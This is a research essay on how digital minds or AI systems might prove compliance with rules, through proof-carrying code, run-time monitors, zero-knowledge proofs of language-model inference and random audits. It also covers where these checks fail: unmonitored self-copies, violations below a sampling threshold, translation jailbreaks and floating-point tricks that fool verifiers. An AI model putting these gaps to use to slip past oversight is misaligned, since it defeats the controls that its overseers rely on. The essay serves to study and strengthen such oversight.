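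But this works only if the other debater finds the message and points it out. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two AIs of equal ability, at least one of them truthful, and that both conditions may be unrealistic. In more complicated disputes, a dishonest debater can also build an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. A protocol with one prover avoids these assumptions, but at present it can check human judgments efficiently only when a few wrong ones don't matter.

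### Tests that may answer "don't know"

A predicate can be useful without deciding every case. Arbital's *Mindcrime* describes the risk that an AI that predicts people by simulating them in detail might create conscious simulations, then make them suffer or delete them. Bostrom and Shulman's concern about harm within an AI's private thought includes such cases. To prevent them, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a nonperson predicate, a computable test that answers either "not a person" or "don't know". It may answer "don't know" about any number of harmless programs, but it must never answer "not a person" about a program that is a person.

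Undecidability does not rule out such a test, because the test can answer "don't know" when a question is too hard. For example, a test that passes every program that stops within 1,000 steps is easy to run. It is safe if no person can be computed in 1,000 steps. That seems very likely, but it is a philosophical premise that no proof system can check.

Arbital gives several reasons why it may be very hard for the test to pass programs that are good enough to be useful. Philosophers disagree deeply about which programs are conscious. The test also cannot pass a whole class of programs that can simulate arbitrary computers, because one of those computers could run a person. This may exclude even simulations of gravity, since an enormous system of moving bodies could encode such a computer. And an AI that looks for the best permitted way to model humans is likely to find one that the test's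 designers did not think of, which may be a person. Arbital suggests that designers could instead build AIs that do not model minds in great detail. Either approach would limit how closely a digital mind could imagine other people.

Similar tests can rule out some motives. If a mind can prove that its decision on an application does not depend on who the applicant is, then spite toward the applicant cannot explain the decision. If the decision does depend on the applicant's identity, the motive remains unknown.

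### Consistent rules and fair rules

A mind or an institution can apply a rule with perfect consistency even if the rule is unfair. Kroll and colleagues call consistent application procedural regularity, and they show how a computer system can prove it to a court or to the public. It has four parts:

- The system used the same rule for every decision.
- The rule was complete and on record before anyone knew whom it would affect.
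- Each decision follows from the rule and the inputs, so that someone with both can reproduce it.
- No interested party controlled any random choices.

The main example in "Accountable Algorithms" is the lottery through which the US State Department awards some immigrant visas. An official could run the lottery program repeatedly until a friend wins, and publishing the program would not expose this. The department can rule it out by committing to the program and the list of applicants in advance and using random numbers it does not control. With zero-knowledge proofs, an agency can show that it followed its rule even if parts of the rule have to stay secret, such as the signs of fraud that tax inspectors look for.

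An agency could prove all this about a rule that rejects everyone born on a Tuesday. Kroll and colleagues note that verifying a program against its specification doesn't establish whether the specification is lawful, socially acceptable or good policy. Some fairness requirements can be stated precisely. A lender can prove that its system ignores applicants' race, which is an independence rule like the one for Ben's door code. But such a system can still treat racial groups very differently, for example by relying on where people live.

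An auditor can use proofs of proximity to compare outcomes for two groups, but someone has to choose how to measure the difference. Acceptance rates of 1 and 2 percent differ by one percentage point, and so do rates of 50 and 51 percent. But the higher rate is twice the lower in the first pair and only 1.02 times the lower in the second. Couteau and colleagues regard the choice between these measures as a normative question and leave it open.

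### Who writes the predicate

Kroll and colleagues explain that legislators often leave laws vague on purpose. They may disagree on the details, be unable to foresee every situation a law will cover, or be unsure which solution will work best. Courts then settle the meaning case by case. Whoever writes a predicate has to settle these questions in advance, and that person may be a programmer with no public mandate and little knowledge of the policy. Kroll and colleagues therefore recommend that agencies and developers agree on the properties a system must have, that rules written into software expire unless someone reviews them, and that designers keep the evidence a court would need to examine a decision later.

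Another approach is to ask the public. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, surveyed more than 450 people with 1,400 questions about when it is appropriate to pass on personal information. They turned the answers into logical rules that a program can check and that can be updated as people's expectations change. This is a practical way to learn what most people expect, but majority expectations may not protect someone with very unusual needs, such as a digital mind whose whole memory others could copy.

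Revising a predicate also makes more work for the prover. Couteau and colleagues note that a new evaluation rule requires a new certificate. In general, a proof of the old predicate also proves the new one only if the old predicate implies the new one. After a stricter rule takes effect, a digital mind might have to search for a new proof even if its behavior already complied. It would therefore have reason to propose predicates that are easy to satisfy and seldom change, while an inspector would have reason to prefer predicates that limit leaks and disputes, such as the independence rule, which would let the mind use almost none of what it knows.

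## Building a mind that can prove its compliance

Once someone has written a norm predicate, an inspector can reject every program submitted without a proof that it satisfies the predicate, including some compliant programs. How much this hinders a builder depends on whether another program does the same things and has such a proof.

### Proof-carrying code

An operating system's kernel controls the whole machine, so faulty code inside it can damage anything. But applications run much faster if the kernel executes some small programs on their behalf. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that a kernel accept such programs from anyone if each comes with a proof that it is safe. They called this proof-carrying code.

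In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user. Each entry has a tag and a number, and the user may change the number only if the tag is not 0. A user wants the kernel to run a seven-instruction program that adds 1 to the number if the tag is not 0.

1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. The program may read its own entry, may write the number if the tag is not 0, and may touch no other memory.
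2. A fixed procedure converts the program's text into a verification condition, a logical statement whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy. The procedure works backward from the last instruction. Each instruction that reads or writes memory adds the requirement that the policy permits this, and each branch adds the requirements of both paths, each on the assumption that the program takes that path.
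3. The user proves the verification condition and attaches the proof to the program.
4. The kernel computes the condition again from the program it received and checks that the attached proof really proves it. If so, it runs the program without any further checks.

Since the kernel computes the condition itself, the user cannot send a proof of something easier. Altering the program in transit will usually change the condition, so the old proof will fail. If the proof still passes, the altered program is safe too. The proof checker was about five pages of C code and took 1.4 milliseconds for this example. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), adds that the producer has to do the hard work of finding a proof only once, and that one checker can serve many policies.

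Necula and Lee's main experiment used packet filters, which look at each packet of data arriving from a network and decide whether an application wants it. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forward in its own code, so that it always finishes. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language:

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Time to check (ms) |
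|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP and address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it. The filters ran about ten times as fast as equivalent filters in the standard system, which interpreted each filter and checked its steps as it ran. They were about 25 percent faster than filters with extra instructions to check each memory access. The TCP filter saved enough time to make up for checking its proof after 1,200 packets when compared with the standard system, and after 28,000 when compared with the filter that had extra instructions. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so 28,000 packets took less than half a minute.

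The four filters were easy to certify. The policy concerned only memory and running time, so a filter that accepted all the wrong packets would have passed. None of the filters contained a loop, whereas a digital mind would probably consist largely of loops. To prove anything about a loop, the producer needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass, so that the proof can proceed by induction. Necula and Lee also certified a 39-instruction routine with a loop, but they had to write the invariant by hand, and they regarded finding invariants as the main obstacle to automatic proofs.

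Researchers have since brought the method to Linux, whose kernel analyzes small extension programs before running them and rejects many safe ones. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that writes u bytes at the start of an 800-byte buffer and then at most 800 − u bytes after them. The kernel's analyzer records only that u and 800 − u each lie between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the second write might reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program. A certificate of 33 steps and 852 bytes shows that u + (800 − u) = 800. Earlier projects used such certificates to get thousands of safe programs accepted. The kernel needs a certificate only where its own analysis fails, so most of a program may not need one.

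### Inspecting, monitoring and rewriting

When a proof is hard to find, the producer can also change the program. Necula and Lee point out that adding a run-time check makes the proof easier, because it then only has to cover what happens after the check succeeds. Their safety proofs for the filters that check every memory access were about as large and as quick to check as the other proofs.

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), worked out how far such changes can go. They compared three ways to enforce a rule. Static analysis accepts or rejects a program before it runs, and must always finish, so it can enforce exactly the decidable rules. A monitor watches the program step by step and intervenes when the next step would break the rule. Program rewriting replaces the program with another before it runs, and has to meet two conditions:

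- The new program always obeys the rule.
- If the old program already obeyed the rule, the new one behaves the same way.

Without the second condition, a rewriter could replace every program with one that does nothing.

Their example is a rule against writing to the first 512 cells of a disk, which hold the code that starts the computer. No algorithm can determine from the text of an arbitrary program whether it will ever write there, but a rewriter can still enforce the rule. Before each step of the program, it inserts a simulation of that step for every symbol the program might read next. If any simulated step would write to the protected cells, the new program stops.

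### The monitored copy

The same construction works for the forbidden message. Given any program A, let A′ be a program that runs A one step at a time. Whenever A is about to send a message, A′ compares it with the forbidden one. If they match, A′ stops. Otherwise it sends the message and continues.

Whatever A is, A′ never sends the forbidden message, because its only send instruction comes right after the comparison. The formal theory T can prove this in a few lines. The proof doesn't depend on A's contents, so it is the same for every program, and the inspector only has to check that the outer layer is in place, which is a syntactic property.

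If A is compliant, the comparison never finds a match, so A′ sends the same messages as A in the same order on every input. Every compliant program therefore has a monitored copy that behaves the same and is provably compliant. This is consistent with the earlier result that every sound verifier rejects infinitely many compliant programs, because for each one it rejects, the verifier can accept a different program text with the same behavior.

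For example, nobody has to prove Goldbach's conjecture to certify a monitored copy of the program that tests it. A mind that has resolved to send the forbidden message if it ever finds a contradiction in mathematics can now keep that resolution and still pass inspection. The argument even covers g, the compliant program whose compliance T cannot prove. T proves that the monitored copy of g complies, and the copy behaves exactly like g. But T cannot prove that the two behave alike, because then it would also prove that g complies. The owner of such a program can therefore satisfy the inspector even though T cannot prove that the monitor will never stop the program.

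"The same behavior" here means the same messages in the same order. The monitored copy is slower, and a very slow one might miss a deadline that the original would have met. Hamlen and colleagues leave open what should count as equivalent behavior, but they show that the standard cannot be too strict. If an algorithm could decide whether two programs are equivalent, as it could if only identical texts counted, then it could compare any program with its rewritten version. The original would obey the rule exactly when the two were equivalent. Static analysis could therefore already enforce every rule about single runs that rewriting could enforce.

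### Where monitoring fails

The argument works for any rule whose breach a monitor can recognize from the run so far and the program's next step, such as the rule that no message to outsiders may contain "1974". The monitor must also have a permitted way to intervene. If it can only stop the program, it cannot enforce a rule that the program must never stop, or that the program must file a report before stopping.

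A monitor can detect some breaches only when it is too late to prevent them. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. A program announces that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to another program, and the first program then uses it again. The breach was the false announcement, but it was false only because of what the program would do later, which no algorithm can predict in general. A monitor would have the same difficulty with a digital mind that makes a promise it will later break.

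Other breaches are never visible to the monitor, and more computing power cannot supply the missing information. A monitor that reads only messages cannot enforce a rule against harm within a mind's private thought. One that reads the mind's whole memory would still need a test for the harm, and nobody has a test that catches harm to simulated people and still lets useful programs pass.

Monitors also cannot enforce information-flow rules. Hamlen and colleagues consider a file whose existence must stay secret. A program obeys the rule if it behaves exactly as it would without the file. A monitor could run a second copy of the program without the file and compare the two. But when one copy sends a message while the other is still calculating, the monitor cannot distinguish a long pause from permanent silence, so it might have to wait forever at a single step.

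A rewriter can enforce this rule by removing the secret file from every directory listing the program requests. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and one that would have reacted to it no longer can. Hiding Ben's door code from the household assistant, however, would change compliant behavior, because the independence rule allows the assistant to tell Ben the code. Instead, a rewriter could run two copies of the assistant on the same input. The first knows the real code and can send messages only to Ben. The second has a false code, say 0000, and sends all the other messages. The second copy's messages cannot depend on the real code, and if the original assistant was compliant, they are the messages it would have sent. This doubles the computation, and if the assistant is a digital mind, it may also mean creating a second mind and deceiving it about the code.

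Rules that something must eventually happen are harder still. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can withhold a program's actions and insert others. Suppose the rule is that a program must eventually record an audit if it does anything. The monitor can withhold every action, while the program runs as if they had succeeded, until the program records the audit. It then releases all the actions in order. If the program never records the audit, none of its actions take effect, which the rule allows.

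This works only if a compliant program always reaches a later moment at which its actions so far satisfy the rule. Suppose a program must close every file it opens, and always opens the next file before closing the last one. It complies, but some file is always open, so the monitor would hold back its actions forever. The same problem arises with a rule that a mind must answer every request, if the requests keep overlapping. Ligatti and colleagues also note that a monitor cannot delay some actions. For example, it cannot pretend to have sent an email if the program needs the reply to continue.

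Rewriting cannot enforce every rule of this kind either. One example is the rule that a program must halt on at least one input. Given a program M, Hamlen and colleagues construct a program N that takes a number i and an input, runs M on that input for i steps, and halts if and only if M has halted by then. Suppose a rewriter could enforce the rule. The rewritten version of N would have to halt on something, and a search would find a number and an input on which it does. One could then run M on that input for that many steps. If M halts, it obeys the rule. If it doesn't, rewriting has changed N's behavior, which is allowed only if N broke the rule, so M never halts on any input. The rewriter would therefore make it possible to decide whether any given program halts on at least one input, which is undecidable.

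### Building from parts that always halt

Melo and colleagues want AI systems built from proven components that always halt. In their most practical design, a judge function examines each output of a neural network and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. This design is a monitored copy that substitutes a message instead of stopping. The judge needs a finished output to examine, and an ordinary neural network always produces one because each pass takes a fixed number of operations.

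Melo and colleagues recognize that loops break this guarantee. An AI agent calls its network repeatedly until its output indicates that the task is done, which may never happen, and a judge that approves each output separately may miss harm done by the whole series. They therefore propose adding a counter, or a hidden parameter that makes the network's output constant after a set number of rounds. Every run would then end in one of a small number of final states, perhaps 32, and human specialists could examine each of them. This would rule out agents that keep working until a task is finished, however long it takes.

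Requiring a program to halt is stricter than necessary for prohibitions, because a monitor can check each step of a mind that runs forever. Melo and colleagues also suggest giving a system a goal whose penalty for continuing grows until stopping is always better. But this guarantees halting only if the system pursues that goal, which somebody would have to prove.

Proving that a system's components comply is also not enough if outsiders can add unproven ones. Melo and colleagues mention that someone can translate a forbidden request into a form the model accepts, then translate the model's answer back. Each of the model's outputs may pass the judge's check even though the combined system does what the judge was supposed to prevent.

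### The cost to a mind

A digital mind could meet a proof requirement either by proving things about its own program or by accepting a monitor. Proving things about its program avoids interruptions but restricts its design. Every loop needs an invariant, and Necula and Lee warn that long sequences of branches can make a proof exponentially large. If the mind modifies its program, it generally needs a new proof, although some changes, such as reordering instructions, often leave the verification condition unchanged. Learning that changes only stored numbers, such as neural network weights, needs no new proof if the original covers every value those numbers could take. But such a proof cannot rely on anything the mind has learned, including discretion.

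A monitored mind can modify itself freely, except for the monitor, because the proof does not depend on how the mind works inside. Ligatti and colleagues assume that a program cannot corrupt its monitor or get around it, so the mind must never gain control of its own output channel. It would also lose some freedom to reproduce, because otherwise it could send an unmonitored copy of itself to another computer, and the copy could send the forbidden message. The monitor cannot decide in general which programs would do this, so it would have to require a monitor on every program the mind sends out. It would also have to recognize disguised programs, which may be impossible without severely limiting what the mind can say.

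Whether a program's running time needs a limit depends on the rule it must follow and the system it runs on. The packet filters could not loop, and Linux requires its extensions to finish on every input. *Rex*, a framework for writing such extensions, enforces termination at runtime because termination is unsuited to static analysis. A kernel needs its extensions to finish because it has other work to do, but a rule against sending a message is no reason to limit running time.

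Interruption is the most serious risk for a mind that would break the rule. When a monitor stops a packet filter, the application loses some packets, but stopping a digital mind might kill it. Gentler interventions have other problems. Melo and colleagues' judge would send words the mind did not choose, apparently in its name, and a monitor that holds back actions but reports them as done would leave the mind with false beliefs about its own past. A prohibition requires none of this. The monitor could discard the forbidden message, tell the mind it has done so and let it continue, and the proof of compliance would be just as short.

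## What proving costs in working systems

The proof that a monitored program complies is short, but an inspector also needs to know that this program, and not another, produced the messages a digital mind sent yesterday. To prove this about a finished run, the prover has to work through the run again in a form a verifier can check. Engineers have measured how much more work this takes than the run itself. They have also measured the work of proving claims about all runs, though for much simpler systems.

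### Ordinary programs

In theory, the spot-checkable proofs of 1992 allowed a weak verifier to check any ordinary computation. In *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them*, Walfish and Blumberg (2015) estimated that proving even a simple computation with the original constructions would have taken longer than the age of the universe. Their research group rebuilt the first practical systems and ran them on the same computers. One test multiplied two 128 × 128 matrices. An ordinary program did this in 3.5 milliseconds, less time than any of the systems needed just to check the result. Verifying would have been faster than multiplying for larger matrices, because the work of checking grows more slowly with size. Walfish and Blumberg called the systems "basically toys", and the provers took several orders of magnitude longer than the plain computation.

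Provers that could handle a wider range of programs had to do much more work. For computations made of many similar parallel blocks, the best prover took 10 to 100 times as long as a plain run. A system that could handle any C program, by simulating a small processor step by step, needed circuits orders of magnitude larger than those of more specialized systems. In another system, one memory access took tens of thousands of times as much work as one basic arithmetic operation. The computation of a digital mind that repeats the same few operations in every layer, as a neural network does, would therefore take much less work to prove than that of one whose program branches irregularly and often looks things up in memory.

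Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, measured how long it takes to prove ordinary code, using a standard hash function. In large batches, a graphics processor (GPU) took 1.3 microseconds per step of the hash to produce the proof, while a single core of an ordinary processor computes such a step in a few tenths of a microsecond. Since a GPU is far more powerful than one core, the true overhead is larger than these times suggest.

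### Language models

Solberg's main subject is the language model. Sable proves that a model with published weights produced a given text from a given prompt. The basic test used Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, and a text of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words). One GPU took 92.5 seconds to produce the proof, and one processor core took 18.8 seconds to check it. Solberg's own software ran the model on the same text in 1.86 seconds, so proving took 50 times as long as running. Proving took about 90 times as long as running the model on a standard engine that uses faster, less precise arithmetic. At a rental price of $2.50 an hour for the GPU, the proof cost 6.4 cents.

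These factors depend heavily on what the model was doing. All but 16 of the 4,096 tokens belonged to the prompt, which a GPU can process in parallel. It has to generate new tokens one at a time, and each took about 37 milliseconds and left most of the GPU idle. Proving time hardly depends on how many of the tokens are prompt and how many are generated. If the model had generated nearly all of them, the run would have taken about two and a half minutes by Solberg's figures, longer than the proof. Commercial services avoid the idle time by generating tokens for many users at once. With 32 users, Solberg's software generated 428 tokens a second, and at that rate proving would take roughly seven to ten times as long as running the model.

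FlashProve, a system built by the AI company Anthropic, handles a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Unlike Sable, FlashProve also keeps the weights secret. By default, though, each FlashProve proof covers only the single token that follows a 1,024-token passage, whereas a Sable proof covers a whole reply. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a standard engine needs to read the prompt.

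Both are much faster than zkLLM, the leading system of 2024, which took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster. Solberg attributes part of the gain to a newer GPU. zkLLM also hides the model's weights.

*VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, November 2026) describes a service that applies such proofs to reward models, which score the answers of other AI systems, often to train them. Its hypothetical example is a marketplace that pays people according to such scores, where a worker might suspect the provider of using a cheaper model than it advertised. For reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the prototype took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds to prove one score, and an auditor could check a score in 1.94 to 5.11 seconds. Proving is therefore too slow for a live answer but fast enough to settle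 a dispute afterward. Most of the time went into tying the calculation to the weights that the provider had committed to. The whole process took 14 to 39 times as long as the calculation of the score within it, but this ratio makes the system look faster than it is, because the calculation itself was slow. It took 11 seconds for 512 tokens on the largest model, while Solberg's software, on a newer GPU, processes eight times as many tokens with a model four times as large in 1.3 seconds.

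| Computation proved | GPU | Proving | Checking | Proof size | Proving time ÷ running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable: 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 18.8 s | 134.8 MiB | 50 |
| Sable: same model, 16,384 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | 40.2 s | 345.7 MiB | 41 |
| FlashProve: 400 billion parameters, 24 passages of 1,024 tokens | H100 | 223 s | – | 18.8 MB per passage | 71–93 |
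| zkLLM: 13 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | A100 | 803 s | – | under 200 kB | – |
| Reward service: 8 billion parameters, 512 tokens | A100 | 206.1 s | 4.1–5.1 s | – | no comparable run |

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain why proving a computation is much slower than running it. GPUs are fast at AI work because they multiply 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic on numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value and commit to it. For one training step of a 7-billion-parameter model, these values take up about 2.9 terabytes. The proof fits on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

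Larger models take less proving time per parameter. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times for a 512-token test on models of different sizes. The largest model had 104 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its proof took only 8.3 times as long (130.6 seconds, up from 15.7). In the mid-sized models, more than half of the proving time went into one step of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others. The time for that step depends more on the length of the text than on the number of parameters.

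Long texts take longer to prove per token. Sable proved four texts of 4,096 tokens each in 253 seconds, but a single text of the same total length took 398 seconds because attention compares every token with all earlier ones. A text of 32,768 tokens did not fit in the GPU's memory. A digital mind built like these models would need more time per token to prove a train of thought that draws on a long stretch of its recent past.

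Learning would also add time. Before FlashProve can prove anything, the model's owner has to spend 39 minutes committing to the weights. That matters little if the weights never change, but a mind that learns from experience changes them constantly. Instead of committing again each time, it could prove each change. Xia and colleagues cite a system that does this for a low-compute form of training that changes only a small add-on to the weights. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, the proof takes two to four minutes per step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

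Making a model's computation provable can also change its outputs, which the table doesn't show. AI systems normally calculate with rounded decimals (floating-point numbers), and the rounding can vary with details such as how many requests the GPU is handling at once. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, so Solberg converted the model to whole-number arithmetic. The converted model is slightly worse, scoring 81.8 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 83.2 percent for the original. On a sample of ordinary text, the two models' most likely next tokens differ 13.7 percent of the time. If a digital mind had to convert itself like this, some of its thoughts would be different.

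### Claims about all runs

Each proof in the table takes a multiple of the computation used by the original calculation, which had already been run. A claim about all runs also covers calculations that haven't been run, and there are far too many to do one by one. The newer Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so the number of possible 4,096-token prompts has more than 21,000 digits. A prover can only prove a claim about all of them by finding a regularity that covers many inputs at once.

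Model checkers look for such regularities in systems with a finite number of states, such as circuits and communication protocols. To find out whether a system can ever reach a forbidden state, a model checker can start with the set of forbidden states, add every state that can lead into the set in a single step, and repeat until the set stops growing. If the set doesn't contain a starting state, the system is safe. The set may contain astronomically many states, but if it is regular enough, a compact diagram can describe it.

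In *iSMC*, Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026) built a model checker that proves its answers interactively. After solving a problem, it sends the verifier a list of the set operations it performed. The verifier questions the prover about these operations, much as in the sum-check protocol, rather than repeating them. Its work depends on the number of operations, not on how long each one took, and a single operation can take exponentially long. In experiments that gave the prover up to 15 minutes per problem, the verifier took at most 3.6 seconds, and its chance of accepting a wrong answer was at most about one in four million. Ordinary certificates probably cannot match this in general, because some would be too long for the verifier to read.

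Proving took 1 to 2.8 times as long as solving. The solver was on average 5.84 times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker that does not prove its answers. These factors are much smaller than Sable's 50, but they multiply the time needed to solve the problem. If no compact diagram describes the relevant sets, the solver may never finish, leaving no answer to prove.

Neural networks are hard to analyze in this way because their behavior comes from millions or billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Researchers hold a yearly competition for programs that verify neural networks. A typical task is to prove, within a time limit, that a network gives a picture the same label after any slight change to its pixels. Such a proof covers only pictures very close to the original.

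A proof that covers all inputs can take less computation if it gives a looser guarantee. Gross and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using very small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number from a short list. Trying every list proves such a network's exact accuracy, but with only 64 possible numbers, there are about 17 million lists of four. A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the network works to treat many lists together. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case, so the accuracy it guarantees is lower than the true accuracy.

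Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required a better understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. Small unexplained errors added up from one part of the network to the next, and the researchers saw this as a main obstacle to using the method. So a short proof about all of a digital mind's behavior would require a detailed account of how the mind works, and any gap would weaken the guarantee.

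In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve, by finding a faster algorithm. Many people had used the hypothesis to explain why this work takes so much computation, since many checking problems contain 3-SAT as a special case and so seemed to need exponential time too. The refutation doesn't make the checks practical, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be too slow to use. If it took 2^√n steps for n variables, for example, it would need 2^1000 steps for a million variables. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, and the safety question for AI agents with limited resources is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as 3-SAT.

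### Checking a sample

Because proving every step takes a lot of computation, several groups have proposed proving only a random selection. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the provider commits to a record of the whole calculation and then reveals a few randomly chosen paths through it. In Song's system, the model runs in its usual floating-point arithmetic, and the provider later proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation were right to within normal rounding error. This avoids converting the model to whole numbers.

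The number of samples depends on how small an error the verifier wants to catch. If a share σ of the calculation is wrong, k random samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)^k. Song uses the Fiat–Shamir method, which lets a cheating provider retry in private. To keep the chance of successful cheating below 2^−40 even after 2^64 attempts, Song needs 105 samples from each of three groups of steps when σ is one half, and 691 when it is one tenth. The number rises roughly in proportion to 1/σ, so catching one wrong step in a million would take more than a million samples.

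Song's default threshold is one half, so the guarantee doesn't cover a provider that skips slightly less than half of the work. The threshold is set there because the usual ways of saving money corrupt much more of the computation than that. For example, a provider that secretly runs a cheaper model gets every step wrong. But a mind that breaks a prohibition may need only one message to do it, which could fall below the threshold.

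### Every second, or one in a hundred

Suppose a digital mind keeps one GPU fully busy, and proving takes 50 times as much GPU time as running, as in Solberg's basic test. At $2.50 an hour, the mind costs $60 a day to run. Proving every second of its operation would require 50 more GPUs, which together would cost $3,000 a day, or about $1.1 million a year. If it had only its own GPU, it would spend 50 of every 51 hours proving what it did in the other hour. A mind that thinks in a single stream of words, as a language model writing for one user does, might need only one extra GPU.

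The inspector would have less computing to do, but not a trivial amount. Solberg's verifier needs 18.8 seconds on one core to check a run of 1.86 seconds, so checking a system that runs continuously would keep about ten cores busy. The proofs would also take up about 6.6 terabytes a day. A monitor could stop a forbidden message, but each proof takes a minute and a half to make and would arrive too late to do so.

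If the inspector audited a random 1 percent of the mind's seconds, proving would take half a GPU on average, or $30 a day, and raise the mind's total bill from $60 to $90. The mind must not know in advance which seconds the inspector will choose. It also has to commit to its memory and inputs throughout the day, because otherwise it could invent a harmless version of any second the inspector asked about. These commitments cover the other 99 percent as well, so they would add to the bill.

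If the mind breaks a rule during a single second, the audit will miss it 99 times out of 100. The chance of catching at least one violation reaches 50 percent when the mind breaks the rule in 69 different seconds, and 95 percent at 299. A penalty more than a hundred times what the mind gains from a violation might deter a mind that weighs the risk against the gain, but it would not prevent accidental violations.

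If a rule concerns only messages, and the mind sends all of them through a monitor, it could prove just the monitor's comparisons rather than its thinking. These comparisons take very little computation, so even a large proving overhead would hardly matter. The mind would have to prove its thinking only for rules about what happens inside it, or about why a message came out as it did.

Proof systems deliberately put most of the work on the prover. That suits a commercial service, where a customer who wants a proof can pay an extra six cents for it. Nobody buys a mind's compliance this way, so the mind or its host would have to pay. A mind that sold its work for a living would then have trouble competing with others that did not have to prove anything. An inspector who paid nothing for proofs would also have little reason to ask for fewer. The law could make the inspector pay for each audit,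 to encourage careful selection.

If a mind were copied, each copy would have to prove its own runs separately, every day. But a thousand identical copies could share a single proof that covers all runs of their program, at least until one of them changed in a way the proof did not cover.

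## When an accepted proof does not mean compliance

Suppose a digital mind pays for all its proofs and the inspector accepts every one. The mind is then provably compliant, because an accepted proof exists that its computation satisfies the norm predicate. It is actually compliant only if the running system does what people meant the norm to require. To get from one to the other, the inspector has to rely on six things:

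1. The predicate expresses what people meant.
2. The formal model in the proof matches the machine.
3. The proof system is sound.
4. The checker works as its designers intended.
5. The computation in the proof is the one that ran.
6. Nothing relevant ran outside it.

The recorded failures come from verified server software, image classifiers and cryptocurrencies, because nobody has a digital mind to test these methods on. Cryptocurrencies are a harsh test because anyone who gets a false proof accepted can often take money.

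### Errors at the edges of a proof

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three systems that keep data consistent across several servers, each with a machine-checked proof of correctness. They found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols that the proofs covered, despite searching those protocols for more than eight months. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so the proofs had been effective at preventing them.

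Eleven of the bugs were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. In one system, the verified part assumed a reliable network, but the servers sent messages in a way that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated old update could overwrite a newer one, so a user could see a reply to a message that had vanished. Another system assumed that one read from the network would return a whole request, and its server could crash when the read returned only part of one.

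A monitored mind also depends on code that the monitor's proof doesn't cover. The proof shows that the monitor compares every message with the forbidden one before passing it on. But if the network code below the monitor then joins two permitted messages into one, the forbidden message may still go out even though the proof is correct.

Three more bugs were in the tools around the verifier, and two could make it approve incorrect programs. The last two were in the specifications. One specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once, though users might well have expected it to. No proof checker can detect such an omission. Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026) point out in *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* that a proof of a misstated theorem passes every check and may establish nothing.

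The faulty components typically had only a few hundred lines of code, so people can test them thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these components that detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Exact proofs about inexact machines

Proofs about neural networks usually treat the network as a calculation with exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 0, because the format cannot represent 2^24 + 1 and rounds it to 2^24. In 64-bit arithmetic the answer is 1. The order of operations also matters. 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 is 1 in both formats, and graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order.

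*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that verifiers that ignore rounding can certify networks that violate the certified property. Other verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proved that this is not enough. These verifiers correctly bound the network's output as computed in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network may give a different output.

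To demonstrate this, they built handwritten-digit classifiers whose behavior changes with the precision or order of the arithmetic. One classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. All eight verifiers they tested missed this kind of switch, as well as one that only a few unusual orders of addition would trigger, though none of the environments in the experiment used such an order.

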